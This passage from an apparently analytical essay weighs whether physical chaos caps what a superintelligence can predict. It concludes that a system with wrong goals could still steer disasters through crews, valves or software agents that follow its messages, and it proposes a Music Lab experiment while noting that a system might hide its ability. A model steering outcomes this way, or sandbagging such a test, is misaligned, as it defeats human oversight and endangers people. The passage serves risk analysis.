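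These experiments all tested systems that existed at the time, so their results are a lower limit on what a stronger persuader could do. The tie under human limits might also end if a later system made much better use of a short message.

### Does chaos cap what a superintelligence can foresee?

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) think that physics limits how far ahead any mind can predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, they consider a mind with unlimited computing power, memory and bandwidth that still has to obey the laws of physics, since whatever limits this mind also limits every weaker one. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and once chaos has magnified this uncertainty to everyday scale, no amount of intelligence can predict the motion.

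The path of a ball bouncing among round pins soon becomes unpredictable. If the pins have a radius of 1 cm and stand 10 cm apart, each bounce multiplies a small error in the ball's path by about 20. An error as wide as an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to about 6 mm after six bounces and about 13 cm after seven, which is wider than the gap between the pins. Even with a perfect model of the table and the fastest computer imaginable, a system that knew the ball's starting position to within an atom's width could predict its path for only about six bounces. Each further bounce would require it to know the start 20 times more precisely, which takes another 4.3 bits.

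Most of the replies accept the physics, which is hard to dispute, but question how much it matters. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that Heninger and Johnson start from the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability, while their title denies omniscience, which is a different thing. A system can be far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion without being able to predict a pinball's path.

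The same commenter added that people with a trustworthy oracle wouldn't ask it to predict unpredictable things. They would ask for plans, and it would offer ones that didn't depend on such predictions. A system with the wrong goals would choose the same kind of plan for its own purposes. Chaos prevents a system from steering outcomes in some ways, but a capable system would use others.

Many important outcomes can be predicted even when the details leading to them can't. Nobody can predict a pinball's path among the pins, but gravity always takes it to the bottom of the table. Someone who opens the gates of a dam can't foresee the eddies in the water but can easily foresee that the town below will flood. In the 2^n inequality, the disaster S is a set containing an enormous number of different histories. The system doesn't have to predict which of them will happen. It only needs an output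 after which nearly all the likely histories fall inside S.

How well a sender can steer outcomes with a short message depends on where the message goes. If it reaches the weather, chaos magnifies its effects beyond anything the sender could have intended. An early download in a crowd that copies earlier choices is little better, because thousands of other accidents also affect the result. A message to a company that ignores the lamps has no effect, and a warning label loses part of its effect. But if a crew drills at whichever site the card specifies, all three bits help determine where they drill, with almost no loss. The same is true of a valve, a bank transfer or a software agent that follows instructions. In these cases the sender needs to know only what the crew or machine does with each message, and its operators have often written that down.

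Heninger and Johnson's cap therefore protects people from a system that would have to control outcomes through turbulence, but gives little protection from one whose instructions a crew will carry out. The time before the cap applies also varies enormously, from the second or two that half a dozen bounces take to the weeks after which weather forecasts fail. Nobody has worked out a comparable figure for companies, elections or wars. People predict such things poorly, but that isn't evidence of a physical limit, because a stronger system might have data and computing power that people lack.

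Researchers could measure part of this with a new version of the Music Lab. They could pick one of the 48 songs at random, ask an AI system to make it finish first by choosing one of eight opening rankings, and run the experiment in many parallel worlds. Only one song can finish first, so by the 2^n inequality a system with this three-bit choice can succeed at most 8/48 of the time on average, or about 17%, compared with about 2% for random rankings. A result near 2% would mean that the system couldn't foresee how the crowd would respond to its ranking, or that it had chosen not to show that it could.
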